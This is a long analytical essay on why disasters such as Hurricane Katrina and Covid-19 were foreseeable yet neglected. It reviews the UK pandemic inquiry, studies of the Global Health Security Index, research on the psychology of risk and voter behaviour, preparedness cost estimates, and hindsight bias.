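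Planning for influenza was sensible, because England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, still considered it the largest predictable threat from any pathogen. Two expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size caused by an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agreed. The criticism is that Britain prepared for influenza and effectively nothing else on that scale.

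Many witnesses, including David Cameron, Osborne, Hunt and Whitty, blamed "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, disagreed that it had harmed Britain's preparedness. Hallett accepted groupthink as part of the explanation but noted that the word alone only describes an outcome.

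This diagnosis is convenient for the people who were in charge because it spreads the blame across everybody. The inquiry also heard evidence for a more ordinary explanation, which is that scientific committees answered the questions officials put to them. Whitty said it would have been very surprising for a committee to study something as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician or someone similar had asked. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee that dealt with respiratory viruses, had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing the matters hers did not cover. Committees that work this way can miss a question even if none of their members is afraid to disagree. Kirchhelle described the weaknesses as well known by 2020, which suggests that people failed to act on a problem they could see.

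### Were these fantasy documents?

The American sociologist Lee Clarke introduced the term "fantasy document" in the 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, which examines plans for huge oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war. A fantasy document is a plan that reassures people that an organisation can control a danger when it lacks the means to do so. The planners may sincerely believe in it. They often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, for example by basing the plan for an enormous oil spill on small spills.

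It is fairer to judge a plan by comparing what the planners promised with what they had at the time than by whether it failed, because any failed plan can look like a fantasy afterwards.

Britain's 2011 strategy meets that test only in part. It claimed that a plan for influenza could be adapted to a disease like SARS, which was a fantasy because nobody had built the testing and tracing that SARS had required. But the strategy did not promise to control a pandemic, and its estimates of deaths were far from reassuring.

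A better example is the UK Biological Security Strategy, which the government published in 2018. According to Hallett, it described Britain's preparedness planning as "globally renowned" and its response system as "swift, scalable and comprehensive". But the system for testing and tracing could not expand beyond small numbers. Cygnus had also shown less than two years earlier that plans for a severe pandemic were inadequate, so the government had the means to check the claim.

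The exercise reports are almost the opposite of fantasy documents, because they listed what was missing. The unfinished Hurricane Pam plan did too, except that it included a timetable for buses that no one had arranged to supply.

An honest report can still give false comfort once someone has set up a process to deal with it. Hancock knew about Cygnus and the Readiness Board and told the inquiry, "I found that reassuring", because a structure with resources seemed to be dealing with the problem. But the board hardly met during his first 18 months in office.

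### The index that ranked America first

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six areas: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness. The United States scored 83.5, Britain 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea, in last place, 16.2. Britain came first for rapid response.

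The researchers who compiled the index worked from public sources, so they could not consider the Cygnus and Alice reports, which the British government had not published, or the unfinished report on Crimson Contagion. A country could earn points for having a pandemic plan even if its own officials knew the plan would not work.

*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) lists six early tests of the index, from March to October 2020, all of which found that countries rated better prepared were doing worse. Such studies usually use the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. If preparedness saves lives, countries with higher scores should have lower death rates, and *r* should be negative. In an August 2020 analysis of 167 countries, it was +0.41.

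One reason is that the researchers had to use reported deaths, and a country that is good at detecting a disease reports more of them. Take two invented countries with equal populations:

| | Ready country | Unready country |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported | 90% | 30% |
| Reported deaths | 90 | 45 |

The ready country has a third fewer deaths than its neighbour but appears to have twice as many. Age distorts the comparison further, because Covid-19 is much more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Suppose the ready country's older population doubles its deaths, from 50 to 100. With its neighbour's age structure, it would have had only 50 deaths, a third of the neighbour's 150.

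The real differences in reporting were larger than in this example. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that rich countries reported about 75 percent of their Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 percent.

The other reason is timing. Goldschmidt compared the 2019 scores of 20 European countries, which have fairly good records and similar age structures, with their reported death rates at four dates.

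| Date | Correlation between score and reported death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The relationship reversed within a year. The first wave largely missed Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, which had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 in July 2020. A year later they had some of the highest. Outside Europe, Vietnam had a middling score of 49.1, and many writers praised it for keeping daily cases mostly in single figures until April 2021. By that September it had more than 13,000 cases a day.

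These figures show that the early verdicts were premature, but they are weak evidence for the index. With only 20 countries, each coefficient is imprecise. The +0.52, for instance, is compatible with anything from about +0.1 to +0.8. National income was also as good a guide as the score to which European countries would suffer most. In July 2021 excess mortality had a correlation of −0.69 with the score and −0.71 with income per head.

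### The *Lancet* study and trust

The largest test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of all infections and deaths, including unreported ones, so the simple reporting problem in the invented example does not explain its result.

The researchers looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. They first adjusted for conditions that governments can do little about in the short term, including altitude, season, income and population density for infections, and age, body weight and smoking for deaths. They then tested whether the remaining variation was associated with measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

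Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with adjusted rates of infection or death. This was true of the GHS Index, its separate parts, and WHO's Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess countries that volunteer. Measures of health-care capacity had no meaningful link with these rates either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored poorly on preparedness but had low rates of both.

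Trust did have a link, but only to infections. The researchers measured trust with surveys that asked people about their confidence in government and whether "most people can be trusted". They calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranks above about three-quarters of countries.

| If every country had at least Denmark's level of | Fewer infections worldwide | 95 percent uncertainty range |
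|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

Both figures hold only if trust itself reduces infections, which the study could not establish. It plausibly could, because people who trust their neighbours and their government may be more willing to follow advice and accept a vaccine. Among middle-income and rich countries, those with more trust did vaccinate more people. But countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which might explain part of the difference. The 40 percent figure is better treated as a reason to study trust than as an estimate of how many infections a trust campaign would prevent.

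Much of the variation remained unexplained, including about 61 percent of the differences in infection rates. Bollyky and colleagues also point out that the designers of these scores meant them to reveal gaps in a country's defences, not to predict how a particular pandemic would go. That is a fair defence of a checklist but a weaker one of a published ranking, which encourages people to conclude that the top country is the safest. Hancock told the inquiry of assurances that Britain was among the best-placed countries in the world, and Hallett thinks documents such as the index may help explain those assurances.

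### Correcting the death counts

Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion two years later. They compared countries of similar income over the first 100 and 300 days of their outbreaks, before vaccines were widespread, and repeated the analysis with successively better measures of deaths. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a score 10 percent higher, which is 5 points for a country that scored 50.

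| Measure of deaths | First 100 days | First 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 9% higher |
| Estimated total deaths | 7% lower | 1% lower |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 15.7% lower | 10.3% lower |

Each correction moves the result towards what we would expect if preparedness works, but only the 15.7 percent figure is clearly different from zero, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 25 percent. The interval for the 10.3 percent figure just reaches zero.

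The *Lancet* researchers had also corrected for unreported deaths and age, using estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The different conclusions must therefore come from other choices. Ledesma's group studied only the first months, when early detection might matter most, while Bollyky's main analysis covered 21 months. Because Bollyky's group tested 28 factors, they set a much stricter standard of significance (a *p*-value below 0.0018) to guard against chance findings. The published interval for Ledesma's 100-day result implies a *p*-value of about 0.004, which would not have met that standard.

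The *Lancet* method may also have understated any real effect. Rich countries tend to have high scores, so by adjusting for income first, the researchers attributed to income any difference in outcomes that either income or the score could explain. Ledesma's group avoided this problem by putting both into the same calculation.

However, the corrected deaths in Ledesma's analysis are estimates from a model that has the least data in the countries with the lowest scores. The researchers also compared reported deaths with three sets of excess mortality figures to see whether high-scoring countries counted their dead more completely. Higher overall scores were linked to more complete counting in IHME's figures but not in those of WHO or *The Economist*. One of the researchers works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit in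 the first months but does not firmly establish one.

### Readiness or wealth?

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and covers the longest period, from 2020 to 2024. The researchers chose 59 countries with complete monthly death records so that they could calculate excess mortality without relying on Covid-19 diagnoses.

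Across all 59 countries, higher scores were linked to lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but only weakly from 2022. When the researchers split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the link shrank within each group and was not statistically significant in most years, so the score did little to predict which countries at a similar stage of development would fare better. Advanced economies had higher average scores (58, against 47) and fewer excess deaths, and this difference produced most of the overall pattern. However, each group had fewer countries and a narrower range of scores than the full sample, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit.

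Jang's group used the 2021 edition of the index, as Ledesma's did for its main results. That edition came out well into the pandemic, so neither study directly tests the forecast available in 2019. The scale had also shifted, with the top score falling from 83.5 to 75.9. Jang's group treats the 2021 scores as a stable trait that countries had before the pandemic, but some countries may have gained points by building laboratories or writing plans in response to it.

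They also looked at the six parts of the index separately for 2021, the year they considered most informative. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower excess mortality. South Korea had built up early detection after MERS, and Britain's exercises had never tested it at scale. The risk environment includes government effectiveness, social inclusion and public trust, which a health ministry cannot create by writing a pandemic plan.

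## Why do people, agencies and voters neglect a danger they know?

Planners in Louisiana and Britain had listed most of what they lacked, then waited years for it. Because the planners knew about these gaps, researchers have tried to explain the delay by studying how people judge risks, how agencies handle information and what politicians gain from prevention. Parker, Stern and colleagues (2009), in *Preventable Catastrophe?*, applied all three approaches to the failures before Katrina, calling them psychological, "bureau-organizational" and "agenda-political". A single decision can have all three kinds of cause, but each kind needs a different remedy. A more vivid warning may persuade someone who underestimates a danger to act, but it will do little for an official who already believes in the danger and has no money.

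### How people judge a danger to themselves

People tend to think themselves less likely than others to suffer a crime, a car accident or a disease. Harford recounts how, in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their prospects with those of other students, to find out whether people were optimistic in general or only about themselves. Overwhelmingly, the students expected good jobs and long lives for themselves, and early heart attacks for their peers. Any one student might have been right, but they could not all have had better prospects than the group's average.

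As Hurricane Sandy approached the American coast in 2012, Robert Meyer, who studies decisions at the Wharton School, found that coastal residents expected even more damage than meteorologists did. But they assumed that other people would suffer it, and a stronger warning about the storm would not have corrected that mistake.

Unlike hurricanes, epidemics grow exponentially, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. If cases double every three days, one case becomes five in the first week. Someone who extends that week in a straight line expects about 18 cases after a month. But ten doublings fit into 30 days, so there will be 1,024, and after another month more than a million. In a 1975 experiment by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, people who forecast exponential growth often guessed too low by a factor of ten, even though, by Harford's account, the quantity doubled only every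 ten months. This error helps explain why so many governments were slow to react in February and March 2020. It cannot explain why they had bought too few masks in the years before, because there was no growth to misjudge then.

Prevention also requires people to accept a sure loss. In *Katrina*, a column written ten days after landfall, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2005) describes a well-known asymmetry. People prefer a sure $100 to a 1-in-100 chance of $10,000, but would rather face a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10,000 than pay $100 for certain. The average gain or loss is $100 in every case. A preparedness budget is like the sure $100 payment, so people resist it even when it would save money on average.

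The pattern cannot be universal, since anyone who insures a house accepts a small certain loss to avoid a large unlikely one. Flood insurance fits Sandman's account better. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, cite research showing that only 20 to 27 percent of households in high-risk American flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. Some uninsured households may have expected, correctly, that the government would help them after a flood.

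In *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards*, Meyer asks why many of the weaknesses that Hurricane Ivan exposed were still there when Katrina struck a year later. He argues that people learn mostly from recent results, expect the future to resemble the present and give too little weight to uncertain benefits that come later. This works well enough for everyday skills, but rare disasters give people few results to learn from. If two neighbours each face a 1 percent chance of a flood every year and only one pays for protection, there is a 90 percent chance that after ten years no flood will have come and the one who saved the money will look wiser.

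Officials are prone to similar errors. *Catastrophe and Change*, a student essay by Von Arb, summarises a study by Parker and colleagues, which found that those responsible for New Orleans had overrated the success of earlier measures, trusted the newer ones too much and ignored criticism. Repeated false alarms had also made them less receptive to warnings. Carl Strock, the general who commanded the Army Corps of Engineers, said, "We figured we had a 200- or 300-year level of protection." The Corps's local office knew that this was too optimistic.

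### What a near miss teaches

A storm that turns away at the last moment can reassure people when it ought to frighten them. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested this in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* by asking people what they would do about a hypothetical threat. Participants decided whether to buy flood insurance in the first study and whether to evacuate in the second. Some also read that they had escaped earlier storms by luck, and they were less likely to protect themselves. The effect persisted in the evacuation study even though the researchers told participants the probability of damage. It also appeared among people who worked with risk professionally, according to a press release on Newswise.

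A near miss can justify a little reassurance. Suppose a resident thinks that a hurricane heading for the city has either a 40 percent or a 10 percent chance of flooding it, and considers the two equally likely, for an average of 25 percent. If one storm then misses, the lower figure becomes somewhat more plausible, and the average falls to 22 percent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a single miss should change the resident's estimate. Ivan also gave no one a reason to trust the floodwalls, because it never tested them.

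In later work by the same researchers, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This distinction fits the pandemic fairly well. After real outbreaks of SARS and MERS, Singapore and South Korea prepared for another, while officials in Britain and the United States could take the same diseases as evidence that existing methods worked.

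The evidence from real evacuations is less clear. In 1996, people in South Carolina fled Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened them later the same season. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what residents did and found no sign that the first, unnecessary evacuation had made people ignore the second warning. Dillon, who worked on the near-miss experiments, cites this result and concludes that the effect of a near miss depends on its kind.

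New Orleans offers a stronger counterexample. Only 44 percent of residents left for Hurricane Georges in 1998, but by an early estimate 80 to 90 percent of the region's people left before Katrina, less than a year after evacuees had jammed the roads to flee Ivan, which missed the city. The two figures cover different areas and are not strictly comparable, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that near misses make people much less likely to evacuate. The designers of the Hurricane Pam exercise, held two months before Ivan, had overestimated complacency, assuming that only 36 percent would leave.

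Psychological biases explain what governments did less well. Howard Kunreuther and Meyer, in a book that Harford quotes, write that emergency officials in early 2005 were "under no illusions" about the danger to New Orleans. People everywhere also share these biases, so biases alone cannot explain why South Korea built testing laboratories after MERS while England did not.

### Warnings that nobody put together

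Barry Turner, a British sociologist, argued in the 1970s that large accidents have an incubation period, during which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards build up unnoticed. This often happens because different people hold different pieces of the evidence. They see how the evidence fits together only after something triggers the accident.

Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, names three obstacles to heeding warnings: epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* gives corresponding examples from business. At Enron, warning signs seemed consistent with what the company already believed. At Barings Bank, people noticed the signs but did not act. When tyres failed on Ford Explorers, nobody had enough information to see the whole problem. All three obstacles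 appear in both New Orleans and British pandemic planning.

| Obstacle | New Orleans | British pandemic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot: the evidence seems to fit existing beliefs | Engineers took the 1985 wall test as proof that their rules were too cautious | Officials believed that a plan for influenza would work for other respiratory diseases |
| Denial: people notice and do not act | The Corps's local office knew that levees were too low and kept building to the old heights | Officials knew what Exercise Alice had recommended and never assigned the 12 actions |
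| Structure: no one has all the pieces | Nobody assessed the combined risk of canal walls and shorter piles | Nobody considered Alice and Cygnus together |

Turner's account is persuasive in retrospect, but its reliance on hindsight is a weakness. Any large agency has unexamined test results and unanswered memos, and most of them never lead to a disaster. To show that scattered information causes disasters, researchers would have to compare agencies that had disasters with agencies that handled information just as badly but had none. Some failures also had little to do with scattered information. For example, the participants in the Hurricane Pam workshops sat in the same rooms and agreed that the buses were missing.

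### The Corps and FEMA as predictable surprises

Bazerman and Watkins's definition of a predictable surprise puts more weight on leaders, who know of a problem and don't act on it. When Irons checked the Corps and FEMA against the definition's four traits, the easiest to confirm was that the danger was growing, because the wetlands that weaken a storm surge were disappearing. A levee manager southwest of the city estimated that the Gulf was in effect 20 miles closer than in 1965. A federal task force had spent $40 million a year since 1990 restoring the wetlands, but a University of New Orleans study found that this work was preventing only about 2 percent of the loss. About 25 square miles still disappeared every year.

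The cost of a remedy also fitted the theory. A plan from early 2001 would have spent $2 to $3 billion diverting river sediment back into the delta. The usual rules would have required Louisiana to match each federal dollar, but the state could afford only 15 to 25 cents. Bazerman and Watkins add that such problems can outlast the people in charge. A leader who expects to leave before the disaster has little reason to take the blame for an expensive solution.

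FEMA had meanwhile become part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Experienced staff left, and in a survey the year before Irons wrote, 80 percent of employees said the agency had become weaker since the merger. Healy and Malhotra calculate that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before 2004. If grants to fire departments are included, preparedness spending roughly doubled, to $3.55 per person, but most of those grants were meant to prepare for terrorism. The change was a response to a real attack, and some of the new equipment could also have helped in a flood, but it left FEMA less able to deal with the disaster it had been studying in Louisiana.

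Irons found the fourth trait, the habit of keeping to familiar arrangements, mainly in the response to Katrina. The National Response Plan of December 2004 included an annex that let federal agencies send help in a catastrophe without waiting for a state to ask. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, never activated it, and FEMA kept waiting for Louisiana's requests. In October 2005 a spokesman explained that the annex was for catastrophes that strike without notice, which would have excluded Katrina because it had been forecast.

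Information from the field also had little effect. Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in New Orleans when the levees broke, reported on 29 August what everyone had described as the worst case. Irons concludes that headquarters discounted or ignored much of what he told it.

This diagnosis is better supported for FEMA than for the Corps. Irons wrote before the Corps had opened its internal records, and inferred much of what was wrong with the organisation from the failure of the walls, though an agency can fail for other reasons. For the canal walls, even the first trait is missing, since the engineers seem not to have known of a problem. Officials did understand the wetlands problem well, but no reform of the Corps would have given Louisiana the money to deal with it.

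### What voters reward

The economist Healy and the political economist Malhotra asked whether politicians win votes by spending on preparedness before a disaster or on relief after it. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 American counties. Relief included payments to farmers for ruined crops and help with removing debris, while preparedness included flood control, beach protection and emergency training.

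Richer or more Republican counties might differ in both spending and votes, so the researchers compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing at each election. They also adjusted for storm damage and for the party's share of the previous vote. They measured spending as:

ln(dollars per person + 1)

The logarithm (ln) reduces the influence of a few counties that received very large sums, and adding 1 gives a county with no spending a value of zero. The table converts the published estimates into the effect of raising spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election.

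| Spending raised from $1 to $10 per person | Change in the governing party's vote share, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.89 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Relief for communities | −0.09 | −0.6 to +0.4 |

Relief spending won votes, at about $27,000 per vote, but preparedness spending did not. Only relief paid to individuals had a clear effect, which suggests that voters reward money they receive themselves. Preparedness money paid to individuals had no clear effect, but that estimate is very imprecise because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

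Presidents seem to have acted accordingly. For each additional percentage point of the vote that a county had given the governing party, it received about 1.8 percent more relief, but no more preparedness money. Before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it spent 5 cents, even counting the grants to fire departments.

Katrina was an exception to the rule that relief wins votes. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the chaotic first days, which had dominated the news, better than the money that came later.

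### How much a dollar of preparedness saves

The same researchers produced the widely quoted figure that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. They first estimated how disaster damage in a county changed after it had received more preparedness money, again comparing each county with itself. A 1 percent increase in spending over two presidential terms went with 0.105 percent less damage in the next term. They then converted the percentages into dollars:

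- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per term, so 0.105 percent of it is $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so 1 percent of it is $6.7 million.
- $49.4 million divided by $6.7 million is $7.37 saved for each dollar spent.

That covers a single four-year term, but a levee lasts longer. The researchers assumed that preparations lose 6 percent of their value each year and that money could earn 4 percent elsewhere. Together, these assumptions make each term's savings worth about 0.68 of the previous term's. Adding up all future terms gives a little over $15:

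7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …)

This well-known result is imprecise, since the published margin of error implies a range from about $3 to about $27. The conversion also treats a 1 percent rise in spending as a 1 percent rise in the logarithmic measure, which exaggerates the savings in counties that received only a dollar or two per person. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, the figure is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If it chose the most useful ones first, the next dollar would save less. Even $3 would be a good return, however, so the evidence supports the conclusion that the United States spent too little more strongly than it supports the specific estimate.

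### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Later studies also find that politicians neglect prevention, but they cast doubt on whether voters want them to. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

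The researchers then asked each respondent about four hypothetical governors seeking re-election. One had increased spending on prevention and one had not, while the other two differed in the same way on relief. The researchers said the increases had required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing either kind of spending helped a governor, but the benefit was 3.3 times as large for prevention. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

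People may approve of prevention in a survey and vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Voters had approved nine of the 11 that state legislatures put on general election ballots, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of legislatures' general election measures on all subjects. With so few measures, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 percent. Still, voters will sometimes pay for prevention. In 2006, after supporters reminded them of Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little.

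Earlier surveys also found public support for spending on preparation. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparation. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor told people what their state was spending on preparation and relief, and on average they wanted about six times as much for both. Legislators tend to believe that the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises that work. If so, some politicians neglect preparation because they misjudge their voters.

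The two sets of findings are compatible because Healy and Malhotra studied how voters used the information they already had, while Gilens's group gave voters information. Farmers who receive a crop payment get a government cheque, but hardly anyone learns that a culvert has been widened. Healy and Malhotra did check whether voters noticed the largest projects and found no effect, but they had no measure of news coverage.

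Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s, gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and residents in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote was 1.9 percent more favourable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that visible prevention can win votes.

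Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the 2024 study, tells officials that they are wrong to expect punishment for spending on prevention. But in Georgia Tech's news item on the study, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he adds conditions that give a cautious politician plenty of reason to wait: the spending must not be wasteful, both parties must support it, and officials must explain why it is needed.

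### Why a sensible voter might distrust prevention

Voters can discourage prevention without being short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot tell what motivates a politician. These voters know that governments spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish a government that spent more.

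A simplified example, not taken from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 percent of politicians are honest and propose a flood project only when the city needs one, which is true one time in ten. The other 20 percent always propose one because the builders are their friends. Voters cannot judge the need for themselves. Out of 100 politicians, 8 honest ones and 20 dishonest ones will propose a project, so a voter who hears of one should put the chance of dishonesty at:

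20 / (20 + 8) = 71 percent

Without the proposal, the voter would have said 20 percent. It is therefore reasonable to vote out the politician who proposed the spending, and an honest politician who expects this may not build a necessary levee. Voters are less suspicious of relief because everyone can see the need after a flood.

The survey evidence only partly supports this explanation. When Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents found it less convincing than several other reasons. But the question was about disaster spending in general, and distrust may matter more when voters consider a real project with a named contractor or a particular canal. The model also implies a remedy that does not depend on changing human nature. If an independent body that voters trust confirms the need, they can no longer infer much about the politician's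 honesty from the proposal.

### Which explanation fits which disaster?

For Katrina, psychology mainly helps explain why some residents who could have left chose to stay. It explains little about those who had no car. Organisational failings better explain the weak canal walls and the slow federal response. Politics best explains why the wetlands kept shrinking, since the remedy would have cost billions and mostly benefited people in the future.

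In the pandemic, the psychological explanation fits the early weeks of 2020 best. Harford admits that in mid-February he believed an epidemiologist's forecast, worked out that it meant about 50 million deaths, and then carried on as usual. He compares the public mood to a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley pumped smoke into a room while people filled in a questionnaire. People sitting alone usually reported the smoke, but those in groups of three were much less likely to react, because each saw that the others stayed calm.

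Organisational causes are easier to document than electoral ones for the years before the pandemic. Hardly any voter had heard of Exercise Alice, so elections cannot explain why British officials failed to assign its 12 actions. Politics may have mattered less directly. Ian Boyd, a former scientific adviser to the British government, wrote in March 2020 that many departments had thought the remedy from Exercise Cygnus "so strong that it would be spat out". If he is right, officials dropped some proposals without putting them to ministers, because they expected a refusal.

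The American election results may not apply to pandemics. Healy and Malhotra's figures mostly concern storms, floods and droughts, which affect only some counties. A pandemic affects every county at once, so there would be little to compare using the same method. In 2023, however, Gilens's group asked about natural and public health disasters separately and found nearly the same support for preventing each.

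### When neglect is a reasonable choice

A government cannot prepare fully for everything. Sandman argues that the right question is "How ready is ready enough?", and that the public should help answer it because the answer depends on values. New Orleans had one of the country's highest murder rates, widespread poverty and poor schools. Levees would have had to compete for money with problems that were certain to hurt people that year.

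A hospital that keeps a tenth of its intensive care beds empty for a pandemic can treat fewer patients in every ordinary year. California bought a large reserve of masks and ventilators in 2006 but cut the reserve's funding after a recession.

Whether the neglect was reasonable depends on how much loss the spending would have prevented. Suppose a disaster on Katrina's scale has a 1-in-200 chance each year and costs the government the $94.8 billion it spent on relief. Preventing it entirely would be worth about $474 million a year, so a $3 billion project would pay for itself in a little over six years. If the project prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would take 63 years. The plan to rebuild the wetlands was probably closer to the second case, since much of the relief went to Mississippi and thicker marshes would not have strengthened the soil under a canal wall. These estimates leave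 out interest and, more seriously, deaths. But they show that a careful official in 2001 could reasonably have hesitated over the largest schemes.

The need to fund schools and hospitals does not justify neglecting cheap measures. FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel to a planning session, and Britain's health department never finished a briefing paper on how South Korea had used quarantine. Paying for the travel and finishing the paper would not have taken a noticeable sum from schools or hospitals. Even for expensive measures, competing needs are a defence only if somebody compared the costs and risks and decided that those needs came first, which nobody had done for the canal walls.

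## How much of a disaster's foreseeability appears only afterwards?

Most of the warnings about New Orleans and pandemics became famous only after the disasters, when people knew what to look for. Someone who searches backwards from a flood will find the documents that predicted it and has no reason to open the others. This is the best reason to doubt that Katrina or Covid-19 was predictable. Doubters can accept that the warnings existed and still argue that officials received many warnings, most of which came to nothing, that nobody could tell in advance which to believe, and that people now overrate how clear the correct ones were. Psychologists have been testing that last claim since the 1970s.

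### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff introduced hindsight bias to psychology in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first of its three experiments, about 370 students in Israel read short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence giving a different ending as the true one, so three of them had false information. Everyone then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

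| Ending | Estimate by students who knew no ending | Estimate by students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with four reported endings. In all 24 cases, students who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely than students who knew no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers learning caution after early defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a canal wall collapsed will find the Avoca Island test report more telling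 than its readers did in 1988.

Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. Another 80 students tried to answer as if they did not know it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated the rating others gave it by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks what officials should have seen before a disaster is attempting a similar task.

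People can reasonably revise their estimates somewhat after an event, because the outcome is also evidence. If the resident considers a 40 percent and a 10 percent chance of a flood equally likely, a flood would raise the average from 25 to 34 percent. Fischhoff accepted this point and also noted that nobody can prove what the right probability of a one-off event was. The two later experiments are therefore better evidence of error, because the students failed to set aside knowledge they had been told to ignore.

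Later studies mostly support the effect but disagree about its size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study, with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled *d* of only 0.12. Both failures also examined depressive symptoms, so they may come from a single project.

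Even at its strongest, the effect in the 1975 experiments was limited. Only 2.1 percent of the students who read an ending rated it as certain. A shift of ten points can make an unlikely outcome seem reasonably likely, but it cannot explain why people now believe experts expected a hurricane to flood New Orleans, since the experts had said so in a newspaper in 2002.

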